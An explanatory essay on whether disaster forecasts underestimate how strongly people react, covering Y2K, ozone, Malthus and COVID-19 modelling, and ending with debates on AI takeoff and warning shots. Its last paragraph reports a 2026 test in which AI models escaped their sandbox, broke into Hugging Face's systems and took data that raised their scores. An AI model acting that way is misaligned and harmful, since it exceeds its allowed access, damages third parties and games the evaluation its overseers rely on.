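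Quiggin also explained why institutions spent so much on Y2K. A manager who proposed to fix faults only when they appeared would gain little if the plan worked, but could expect blame and perhaps a lawsuit if it failed. A manager who repaired everything in advance ran almost no risk. Such incentives can produce a large response to a small danger, so the amount of effort spent on Y2K is poor evidence of how serious the bug was. Quiggin accepted that the repairs had prevented some minor problems, and he would still have repaired a few critical systems in advance.

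At least one Y2K forecaster, the Australian Treasury, did take account of people's reactions. It pointed out that everyone knew exactly when the problem would strike, so firms had time to make other arrangements. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

### The preparedness paradox

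When people prepare well for a disaster and it does not happen, their preparations look unnecessary. This preparedness paradox explains why the argument over Y2K has lasted so long. Both sides expected 1 January 2000 to pass quietly, one because engineers had repaired the computers and the other because the computers had never been in much danger.

Some invented figures show how little a quiet day proves. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the bug was serious and that it was trivial. If it was serious, the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing a disaster, and if it was trivial, there was no chance of one. After a quiet New Year's Day, the probability that the bug was serious falls only from 50% to about 49%:

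0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

A country that made few repairs is a much better test. If it had only a 20% chance of escaping a serious bug, its escape lowers the probability that the bug was serious from 50% to about 17%. But if other countries' repairs and last-minute fixes raised that chance to 70%, the probability falls only to about 41%. This is why the two sides argued so much about Italy.

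The paradox can discredit a good forecast, but it can also protect a bad one. Quiggin observed that advocates of large Y2K repair programmes could always credit them with the absence of problems. He found no serious evaluation of the spending afterwards. Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion, and the official account was a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. According to Quiggin's *Y2K*, hardly anyone had changed their mind twenty-five years later.

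An apparent false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next warning. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers after the date change, 63% thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Someone who expects society to respond to a new danger partly because it responded to Y2K should allow for this possibility.

### Ozone and Malthus

There is much better evidence that the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, was in danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it ended almost all production of CFCs, and the layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a NASA team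 led by Paul Newman simulated what would have happened without regulation and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

Few of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking applied to ozone depletion. It was gradual and measurable, the public feared skin cancer, and the few companies that made most of the CFCs could develop substitutes. The treaty also discouraged free-riding by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. The case shows that governments can cooperate under favourable conditions, but it does not show that forecasters had underestimated governments. Many early projections were conditional on CFC production continuing at a constant rate, so the treaty did not prove them wrong.

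Thomas Malthus is an even weaker example. In 1798 he argued that unchecked population grows faster than the food supply. Adams took this as a prediction that the world would run out of food, which farmers then proved wrong with better technology. One of Schubert's commenters objected that Malthus had said food would run out only if population grew without limit, which he did not think was inevitable. Hunger, disease and war could check population by raising the death rate, and celibacy and later marriage could do so by lowering the birth rate.

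Malthus had therefore included a human response in his theory. He failed to foresee how much more food farmers would learn to grow, and that families would have fewer children as they became richer. Most farmers who bought fertiliser and better seed were trying to get a larger harvest, not to avert a famine that Malthus had described. His example shows that extending a trend can mislead, but it is weak evidence of how hard people work to avoid a danger they can see.

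### Disasters that people saw coming

In the 1980s, Newfoundland's inshore fishermen complained that cod were becoming scarce. Government scientists overestimated the stock for years, and when they did recommend deep cuts, ministers who wanted to protect jobs set quotas well above their advice. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

Elster's account of overfishing explains why foreseeing a disaster may not be enough to prevent it. Pig farmers can stop making their mistake once they understand that other farmers reason as they do, but fishermen may understand each other perfectly and still deplete the fish, because each of them gains by fishing no matter what the others do. A forecaster who credits people with more intelligence should therefore not always expect fewer disasters. Someone also has to change the incentives, and in Newfoundland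 the government had the power to do so but acted too late.

Climate change combines free-riding with slow, diffuse harm. Governments signed a treaty on it in 1992, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Quiggin pointed out that governments spent heavily on Y2K with almost no peer-reviewed research to guide them, yet have not acted vigorously on climate change despite decades of research. Even so, they have not simply sleepwalked. Ten years ago, most projections of warming by 2100 under existing policies were above 3°C. Most are now below 3°C, partly because governments subsidised solar and wind power until they became cheap.

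The Second World War doesn't fit neatly with either side's view. Winston Churchill and others warned of German rearmament for years, and the war still came. But the British government did respond to the danger. It rearmed, and in 1938 it pressed Czechoslovakia to give up territory in the hope of keeping the peace. The effort failed largely because Hitler was willing to go to war. A forecaster in 1935 could have correctly predicted that Britain would try hard to avoid a war and still have been wrong to conclude that war was unlikely.

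### What a fair test would need

One commenter answered Schubert with a list of disasters that nobody stopped. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert asked whether these were just cases of sleepwalking or cases where people had wrongly predicted that someone would act. Only the latter would be evidence of a bias opposite to the one he described.

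The same standard applies to his own examples. An averted disaster shows sleepwalk bias only if somebody predicted that people would fail to avert it, and the forecast was wrong for that reason. Marx fits fairly well, since he expected the ruling classes to fail. Y2K fits only in part, and the early ozone projections hardly fit.

Examples picked by someone who knew how they turned out cannot establish a bias, even if they fit the claim. Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to list both disasters that people averted and disasters that happened despite warnings, so a proper test needs a representative sample of predictions. Failed predictions of doom are famous because they failed, whereas people tend to remember an accurate warning as part of the history of the disaster. The historical record also cannot include a disaster that killed everyone, however likely such disasters may have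 been.

To build a fair sample, researchers would collect every forecast of disaster from a fixed source, such as a country's official risk reports over 20 years, without looking at the outcomes. Each forecast would need a probability, a deadline and a clear definition of the disaster. The researchers would also have to separate predictions from warnings.

The sample would also have to be large. If ten independent forecasts each give a 30% chance of disaster and are accurate, about three disasters should happen. But there is still about a 15% chance of one or none, so a single disaster in ten would be weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. With 200 such forecasts, about 60 disasters should happen, and a total of only 35 would be very hard to explain by luck.

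A low total would show that the forecasters were too gloomy, but they might have exaggerated the danger itself, as experts did with the embedded chips, rather than underestimated the response. To find out, researchers could also ask forecasters for the probability that people will take a specific step by a certain date. For an epidemic, this might be the chance that a government closes schools within a month. If forecasters give such steps a 20% chance on average and governments take half of them, the forecasters have underestimated how much people will do.

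## How COVID-19 forecasts went wrong about human behaviour

The COVID-19 pandemic is closer to a fair test of sleepwalk bias than Y2K or the ozone layer. In early 2020 many people made numerical forecasts about the virus for specific dates, and anyone could check them within months. But the pandemic was a single event, and most of the forecasts that writers still discuss are ones they picked afterwards. It is therefore better evidence of how forecasts get behaviour wrong than of how often they do.

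Epidemic forecasts depend on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. R0 is its value at the start, when nobody is immune and nobody has changed their habits. R depends on the virus and on how many people an infected person meets. A forecaster who expects only immunity to lower R therefore assumes that people will keep meeting each other as often as before.

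### What Report 9 assumed

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published the best-known forecast of the pandemic, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The team simulated epidemics in Great Britain and the United States, using a model that placed people in households, schools and workplaces, where the virus spread when they met. They set R0 at 2.4 and estimated that 0.9% of infected people in Britain would die. They predicted that if nothing slowed the epidemic, 81% of both populations would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

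These totals assumed that governments took no measures and that individuals did not change their behaviour voluntarily. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely when they gave the results, and earlier in the paper they wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. The figures were conditional, like the engineer's forecast about the dam, so a lower death toll does not refute them. The figure of 510,000 deaths is easier to remember than the assumption behind it, but a World Economic Forum (2020) summary for general readers did repeat the assumption.

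Ferguson and colleagues used this scenario as a baseline for comparing policies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best form combined isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s away from other people. It would halve deaths, but demand for critical care would still peak at eight times capacity. For countries that could manage it, the team therefore preferred suppression, pushing R below 1 and keeping it there.

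The missing reaction matters more in the mitigation scenarios than in the baseline. Ferguson and colleagues specified how many people would comply with each measure (for example, 70% of households for isolating the sick and 50% for household quarantine), but they added no voluntary caution beyond that. In the model, healthy people under 70 kept meeting each other even as the need for hospital beds grew to many times the supply. Real people would probably have stayed at home long before that, so the scenarios probably overstated how fast people would die under a moderate policy.

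The team had adapted a model built to plan for pandemic influenza, and modellers already tended to leave out voluntary caution before COVID-19. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the studies supporting influenza plans assumed no widespread change in behaviour apart from the measures they were examining.

Report 9 may also have helped to prevent the epidemic it described, since the British government tightened its advice on the day of publication and ordered a lockdown a week later. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) models this feedback by letting how much contact people have depend on the state of the epidemic and on forecasts of it. In the model, the faster people responded, the lower the peak in infections.

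### What happened instead

By early July 2020, after the first wave, doctors in the United Kingdom had recorded COVID-19 on about 55,000 death certificates, roughly a ninth of Report 9's baseline. By mid-2023 the total was about 227,000, and the United States had counted more than 1.1 million deaths. These later totals are around half of the baseline figures, but they built up over three years and include deaths from more contagious variants, whereas the baseline epidemic was a single wave lasting a few months. Most of the British and American deaths after mid-2021 also came after vaccines had made infection much less dangerous for most adults.

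Official counts of COVID-19 deaths miss people who died without being tested, so statisticians also estimate excess deaths, the number above what they would expect in normal years. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. The United States had about 930,000 excess deaths. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, and they are lower where restrictions prevented other deaths, such as those from influenza.

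NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of people in 11 European countries had caught the virus by 4 May 2020, and that lockdowns and other measures had saved about 3.1 million lives there, including 470,000 in the United Kingdom. The first estimate shows that the wave stopped long before immunity could have stopped it. The second compares actual deaths with the deaths expected if people had carried on as usual without the measures, so it includes lives that frightened citizens would have saved without government action.

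Forecasters who did allow for a response could expect too much of it. Truth or Fiction (2020) recounts that in late March, with restrictions in force, Neil Ferguson thought British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Hospital deaths alone passed that number on 25 April.

### Wei Dai's 190 to 760 million deaths

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, was much more pessimistic. On 1 March 2020 he predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would eventually die. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from mid-2020, treats this as one of several forecasts that underestimated how strongly people would react.

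Behaviour seems to have been the smaller part of the error. Half the world was about 3.9 billion people, so Dai's range implies that 5–20% of those infected would die. Early data had suggested that 10–20% of infected people of all ages would need hospital care, and most of them might die if hospitals collapsed. Martin later worked out from British figures that only about 2.3% of infected people had gone to hospital.

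We can separate the two errors by using a forecast that had better figures for severity but still assumed no reaction. Imperial College London's *Coronavirus pandemic could have caused 40 million deaths if left unchecked* (2020) estimated that the virus would have killed about 40 million people in 2020 without any preventive measures. Even the bottom of Dai's range is almost five times that. Behaviour and vaccines could explain only the remaining gap, from 40 million down to about 15 million excess deaths over two years.

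Dai's forecast of infections was nearly right. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that about 44% of the world's population had caught the virus at least once by November 2021, before the very contagious Omicron variant spread. Caution delayed many infections without preventing them, but the delay saved a great many lives because vaccines arrived in the meantime.

### Doubts about whether people would comply

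Report 9's baseline left out the public's reaction. British officials considered it but underestimated how long people would tolerate restrictions. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, warned that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, made the same point three days later. *Behavioral Fatigue*, an article on the idea's origins, quotes the minutes of a 13 March meeting of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory committee for emergencies. In them, the committee conceded that the evidence for such fatigue in quarantine was "not strong" but called the effect intuitive.

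A parliamentary report later concluded that this kind of doubt had affected policy. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the report found that the government at first tried only to manage the spread of the virus because testing was limited, there was no vaccine, and it believed the public would not accept a long lockdown. The report called the policy a "serious early error". Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, said he had shared the groupthink that every pandemic should be fought like influenza.

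It is less clear who was responsible for the doubt. Martin blamed behavioural scientists advising the government, who he said were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown. Members of SAGE and its behavioural subgroup have denied that the idea of fatigue came from them. A witness from the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a British government unit, told a UK parliamentary committee much the same. The company has since argued that there was strong evidence that most people would comply with tough measures and keep complying. *The UK COVID-19 Response*, a 2020 critique, reports that behavioural scientists objected at the time that such fatigue had not been documented.

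*Key themes, lessons and recommendations* (Hallett, 2025), the second volume of a public inquiry's report, found that several government teams gave overlapping advice on behaviour, and that nobody was properly accountable for the advice on fatigue. So most of the people who misjudged the public were probably not specialists in behaviour.

The public did comply. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* followed 50,000 British adults for the first 11 months of the pandemic. Their average compliance fell only slightly between the first lockdown and mid-autumn, then returned to its earlier level in the winter wave. A minority became much less careful and did not fully return to their earlier level of compliance. Participants reported their own behaviour and probably overstated their compliance, but the quick fall in infections during the first lockdown also suggests that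 people complied.

Even the government's modellers could not estimate how policies would change people's contacts. A working group of SPI-M-O (2020), the official committee for epidemic modelling, said so on 25 March, two days into the lockdown, and called "good" and "poor" compliance subjective measures. If a government never asks for a lockdown because it wrongly expects people to refuse, it will not discover its mistake. Britain discovered its mistake only when it had run out of milder options and imposed a lockdown.

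### The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect

Martin thought that nearly all of the overly pessimistic forecasts correctly expected governments to plan badly but underestimated how forcefully governments and individuals would react once the danger was close. He named this reaction the Morituri Nolumus Mori (MNM) effect, after a motto in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero* that means "we who are about to die don't want to". It is a strong, late, short-term reaction to visible danger, and people do not sustain it when the threat no longer seems imminent.

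One of his examples is Robin Hanson, who argued on 19 March that governments should not expect much success from copying only a few surface features of China's policy. Within two months, countries from New Zealand to Germany had suppressed their first waves by copying some of China's measures but not the harshest. Tara Kirk Sell, an American researcher on health security, said she had little faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States until she saw them work.

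Martin's examples are not a representative sample. Many are from LessWrong and nearby circles, and he did not say outright that they had been wrong until April, when much of the evidence was in. He also reported that professional forecasters had done better. The forecasting company Good Judgment gave only a 1% chance that more than 80 million people would die, and its best forecasters, like those on the forecasting site Metaculus, consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Martin thought they did better because they had allowed for how people would react. If so, underestimating that reaction was a common but avoidable mistake in early 2020.

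Schubert commented on the post that the MNM effect was close to his own idea of sleepwalk bias, and Martin agreed that they had found the same thing independently. The MNM effect is more specific about timing, because it describes weak preparation and official reassurance followed by a sudden change. Sleepwalk bias would also cover a disaster that people averted by careful work years in advance.

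### A control system around R = 1

In mid-2020 R was close to 1 in the United States and many other places, which is odd because nothing about the virus makes 1 a likely value. Scott Alexander suggested a possible reason on his blog Slate Star Codex, and Martin adopted it. People become frightened and stay at home when cases rise, which lowers R, then relax and go out when cases drop, which raises it again. Engineers call such an arrangement a control system. A thermostat, which holds a room near a set temperature, is another example.

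A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let D be the number of daily deaths per million people, and suppose that

R = 3 × exp(−0.3 × D).

With no deaths, R is 3. Each additional daily death per million people lowers R by about a quarter of its current value. If D, the number of daily deaths per million, is 1, R is about 2.2 and the epidemic grows, while at D = 6, R is about 0.5 and it shrinks. Deaths level off where R equals 1, at D = ln 3 / 0.3, or about 3.7. In a country of 67 million people, that is about 245 deaths a day.

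If the virus is instead twice as contagious, with a starting R of 6, deaths settle at ln 6 / 0.3, or about 6.0 per million. This is only 63% higher, because people become more careful as deaths rise. But if people are half as sensitive to deaths, the number of deaths doubles.

If people don't change their behaviour, only immunity can end the epidemic. The share of people infected in one wave, z, then satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z), where R0 is the starting R. If R0 is 3, about 94% of people are infected.

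| Starting R | Sensitivity to deaths | Daily deaths per million where R = 1 | Infected in one wave if behaviour is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 94% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 6.0 | over 99% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7.3 | 94% |

If 0.9% of infected people die, the wave with fixed behaviour kills about 8,500 people per million within months. In the control system with a starting R of 3, about 1,300 per million die in a year, or roughly 3.5 a day. The United States recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, which is also roughly 3.5 a day per million from March to December. The close match is partly luck, because the US daily figure ranged from under 2 per million in early July to more than 7 in December.

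The model leaves out growing immunity, so it works reasonably well over one year but not over five. At a fatality rate of 0.9%, 3.7 daily deaths per million mean that about 15% of the population catches the virus each year. The resulting immunity would lower R a little, and after a year daily deaths would settle at about 3.2 per million instead of 3.7.

It also assumes that people react at once, but people who died of COVID-19 had usually caught it about three weeks earlier. Report 9 assumed about 6.5 days between one infection and the next, so three weeks is enough for three rounds of infection. Over three rounds, infections multiply 27-fold if R is 3 and more than 500-fold if R is 8. This is why Martin thought the MNM effect would have worked very well against a virus with an R0 below 2 and would clearly have failed against one with an R0 of 8. The delay also makes people overcorrect, so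 R swings around 1 instead of settling there. In a later update under his post, Martin noted that R in the United States was swinging around 1 and had reached it for the third time.

Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha found a similar pattern more widely in *Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (2020). They compared the growth of daily deaths across countries and American states, starting from each place's 25th death. Growth rates varied widely at first but fell close to zero within 20 to 30 days almost everywhere, and R then stayed around 1. The places had very different policies, which suggests that something besides policy helped slow the spread.

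However, part of the pattern is arithmetic. If an epidemic goes through 50 rounds of infection in 11 months and ends with ten times as many new infections as it began with, R must have averaged about 1.05. No long epidemic can have an average R far from 1. The arithmetic doesn't explain why growth stopped so early, when only a few per cent of people were immune, but people's reaction to deaths explains this well.

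In a 2021 paper, Atkeson fitted a model of this type to deaths in the United States and Britain. The model closely matched the first year of the pandemic once he allowed for the seasons, a more contagious variant and a single drop, late in 2020, in how strongly people responded to deaths. That drop is a form of fatigue, which British officials had feared would set in within weeks but which took most of a year in Atkeson's model.

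### How much of the caution was voluntary

If people react to deaths on their own, businesses should lose customers even where governments order nothing. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tested this with location data from about 45 million American mobile phones, covering visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April.

A simple comparison of places with and without stay-at-home orders suggests that the orders roughly halved visits to businesses. But a frightening outbreak both keeps customers at home and prompts officials to issue orders, so this comparison can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses on either side of a legal border within the same commuting zone, an area in which people live and work. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois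 towns had an order and the neighbouring Iowa towns did not, yet visits fell steeply in both. The orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the overall 60-point fall in visits.

Several other results suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

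The border comparison could understate how much governments changed behaviour. An order in Illinois or a president's speech may also have frightened people in Iowa, but the method counts only the additional effect of being under the order oneself. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, although that study could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. The comparison also measures visits to shops rather than infections, and a ban on large indoor gatherings might prevent many cases while hardly changing the number of visits.

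Lockdowns could still have been useful despite these results. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the reduction in their own risk, and that they do not fully consider the harm of infecting others. A commenter on Martin's post suggested that the MNM effect appeared only because staying at home protected the people who did it as well as everyone else.

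### Epidemic models with and without behaviour

Some epidemiologists had described the problem before the pandemic. *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz, 2018) compared a standard epidemic model with one in which people reduce their contacts as cases rise. The two epidemics grew at almost the same speed at first, but the one with changing behaviour infected far fewer people in the end. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from early cases which kind of epidemic is under way.

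Eksin and colleagues simulated outbreaks in which people changed their behaviour. They forecast these outbreaks with two models, using a standard statistical method to update the forecasts as each new observation came in. The updates corrected the early errors of the model that allowed behaviour to change, but the model that assumed fixed behaviour continued to forecast badly.

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. They fitted one model with fixed behaviour and three in which transmission falls as deaths rise, one of which has the same exponential form as the small model above. The behavioural models fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. In the comparison they report most fully, the exceptions were Iowa and New York.

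Compared with the behavioural models, the model with fixed behaviour underestimated how contagious the virus was, with an R0 typically about 1.3 lower, but overestimated total infections. This happened because a single constant rate of spread had to fit both the steep rise in deaths and the long decline, which produced a moderate rate that never fell. The behavioural models start with a faster spread and let it slow down. Pant and colleagues also proved that, for a given R0, fixed behaviour never produces a smaller epidemic than behaviour that reduces transmission.

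The excess in total infections was small, typically about 3 percentage points and at most 8. This doesn't show that ignoring behaviour is harmless, because Pant and colleagues fitted their models to the whole first wave, including the decline, which already reflected people's caution. They also left out places where deaths levelled off after the peak instead of falling, which is where a control system might have been easiest to see. Someone forecasting in early March had data only from the rise.

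A forecaster could measure behaviour instead of guessing at it. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared a model that used Google's data on people's movements with two that calculated behaviour from the state of the epidemic. The paper tested how well all three fitted past deaths and forecast four weeks ahead during the first wave in nine places, including Bogotá, London and Jakarta. No model was best everywhere, but the better of the two that calculated behaviour often did as well as or better than the one that used movement data. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, emergency measures had reduced people's movements early in 2020, and the movement data misleadingly suggested that the epidemic would soon start to decline.

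The models could produce similar death figures with very different estimates of how contagious the virus was. For Santiago de Chile, the movement model estimated an R0 of 4.2, while the other two estimated less than 2. A good fit to the death toll is therefore weak evidence that a model correctly describes how people behaved. None of the three models separated voluntary caution from obedience to orders.

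### Predicting the social effects

Including behaviour in a forecast helps only if the forecaster knows roughly how people will behave. *Behavioral scientists and laypeople misestimate societal effects of COVID-19* describes a spring 2020 survey in which 717 behavioural scientists and 394 ordinary Americans predicted how the pandemic would change aspects of social and psychological life. Their estimates of the size of these changes were off by more than 20%, and fewer than half predicted the direction correctly. The scientists did no better than the ordinary Americans.

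Six months later, the researchers asked scientists and lay people to judge the changes that had already happened, and their answers were just as inaccurate. But in a separate survey, people named behavioural scientists as the profession most likely to predict such changes well.

These questions were about society in general, which is harder to predict than whether people would stay at home to avoid infection. The results suggest that a forecaster who replaces "no reaction" with a confident guess about the reaction may just make a different error, and would do better to use a wide range. They do not show that forecasters always underestimate the public.

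### A strong reaction, but late and uneven

The MNM effect did not prevent a very bad first wave in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the response of the country's four governments "too little, too late". It cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In their worst-case planning that March, government modellers assumed that infections doubled every 3.3 days, which means they more than quadrupled in a week. The inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

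The governments then repeated the mistake. They gave little thought to a second wave. In the autumn, England imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, and needed another national lockdown in November. A few weeks later, the more contagious Alpha variant caught all four governments unprepared, although the inquiry considered it entirely foreseeable. They did better in 2021, when they delayed lifting restrictions because of the Delta variant so that more people could be vaccinated.

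The reaction was also very disruptive. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, and school closures kept some 1.5 billion pupils at home that April. If Goolsbee and Syverson are right that customers mostly stayed away by choice, much of the economic loss would have happened without any government orders. But a country that acted while it had few cases could have used milder measures for a shorter time.

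The reaction worked much better in some countries than in others. Martin gives R values of about 0.4 for Wuhan under lockdown and 0.6 to 0.8 for Europe's lockdowns, while R in the United States stayed around 1. He concludes that planning adds to the instinctive reaction, so even a little foresight could make the epidemic shrink instead of causing deaths at a steady rate. In Britain, older people, disabled people and some ethnic minorities were more likely to die, and the restrictions themselves harmed many vulnerable people. The inquiry found that this harm was foreseeable and that neither planners nor ministers had given it enough thought.

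## Whether AI would provoke a reaction as the pandemic did

Martin wrote about COVID-19 partly to learn how people might behave in a worse emergency. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* he imagined an AI takeoff lasting a couple of years. The warning signs grow slightly every day, and most people ignore the safety researchers who point them out. People learn little from small disasters, while governments and major news outlets say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict or ban AI development either just before the crisis hits or just after it is too late.

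Someone who expects a late reaction of this kind to help has to accept four premises:

1. People will see the danger in time.
2. The people who have to act will gain by being cautious.
3. Late action will still work.
4. People will agree about the danger well enough to act on it.

In the pandemic, health agencies published the number of deaths every day, staying at home protected the people who did it, and the virus spread slowly enough for lockdowns to reverse its spread. People did not always agree about policy, but those who argued about it still avoided crowds. AI differs from the pandemic on each of these points.

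### An exchange in 2020

Writers on AI safety began arguing about the comparison during the pandemic's first wave. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. She thought such a takeoff should let institutions learn from weaker AI, act on warning signs and agree in good time that the problem was serious.

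Krakovna argued that institutions had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and wasted most of them. Governments had dealt with SARS but did not apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

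Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that institutions had handled the pandemic badly but doubted that they would do as badly with AI. He expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful, so people could learn about them from weaker systems. The pandemic, by contrast, had brought new problems such as worldwide shortages. Most institutions had taken about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for the virus but would be quick in a takeoff lasting years. Shah also thought people could prevent the problem by not deploying a dangerous AI. He conceded that AI might never cause the kind of crisis that forces quick decisions.

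A commenter called Raemon replied that governments had failed at problems experts understood well before 2020. Shah accepted that this undercut his point about new problems but kept the other two. He thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if aligning it proved impossible. On that basis alone, he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%.

Barnett objected that the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one because the virus had appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he expected AI to do a lot of important economic work before the world changed beyond recognition, with effects as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna answered that the rushed response in early 2020 was like a response to a takeoff lasting months, but the years of poor preparation before it, despite several earlier epidemics, were like a response to a slow one. She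 also doubted that familiarity with AI would make people expect something more powerful. If every home had a robot, she argued, some people would worry more about general AI, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than any of them. Krakovna's pessimism depended on institutions not improving, and Wei Dai expected that they would not. He argued that political dysfunction is such a well-known problem that people would already have applied any easy fix.

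### Waiting for a fire alarm

People in a burning building often look to see what others are doing. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses this experiment to explain what fire alarms do. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it at once, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

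Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. He wrote that leading researchers would believe AGI was near only when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when AI's intelligence impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. He thought these signs would come too late. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, quoted his warning that people who waited for an alarm would "not act until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

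This fitted his older picture of a brain in a box in a basement, in which AI has no large visible effects until a small team's program takes off. Barnett replied in 2023 with three reasons for expecting society to respond. People think ahead and often listen to experts. AI improves noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate and study its failures. And people care about not being killed. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing a model in a simulation or having a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers.

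Events have gone against the basement scenario. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI.

The fire-alarm argument has held up better, though Yudkowsky overstated it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it, as Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recounts. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, argued that everyone at these companies now knows that their executives accept support for a slowdown. Such shared knowledge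 is close to what Yudkowsky thought no event would ever create. But the letter did not commit any company to slow down, and its signatories already worked with the technology.

### Warning shots

In 2022 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argued that governments would probably waste a warning shot, meaning an AI accident that might persuade people who had ignored the experts. His evidence was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Governments still funded this research even though a pandemic had just killed millions of people and only a few researchers had much interest in continuing it. Soares expected AI to be much harder to restrict, because enormous economic interests favour it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

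Commenters offered counterexamples, such as the work on Y2K, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and the tracking of asteroids. One argued that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Soares's example has also become weaker, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and it did not bind other countries.

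AI has since produced an event that many people called a warning shot. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI models' ability to exploit software flaws. The models could reach only an internal service for downloading approved software, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it, used that flaw to break into other OpenAI systems and eventually reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

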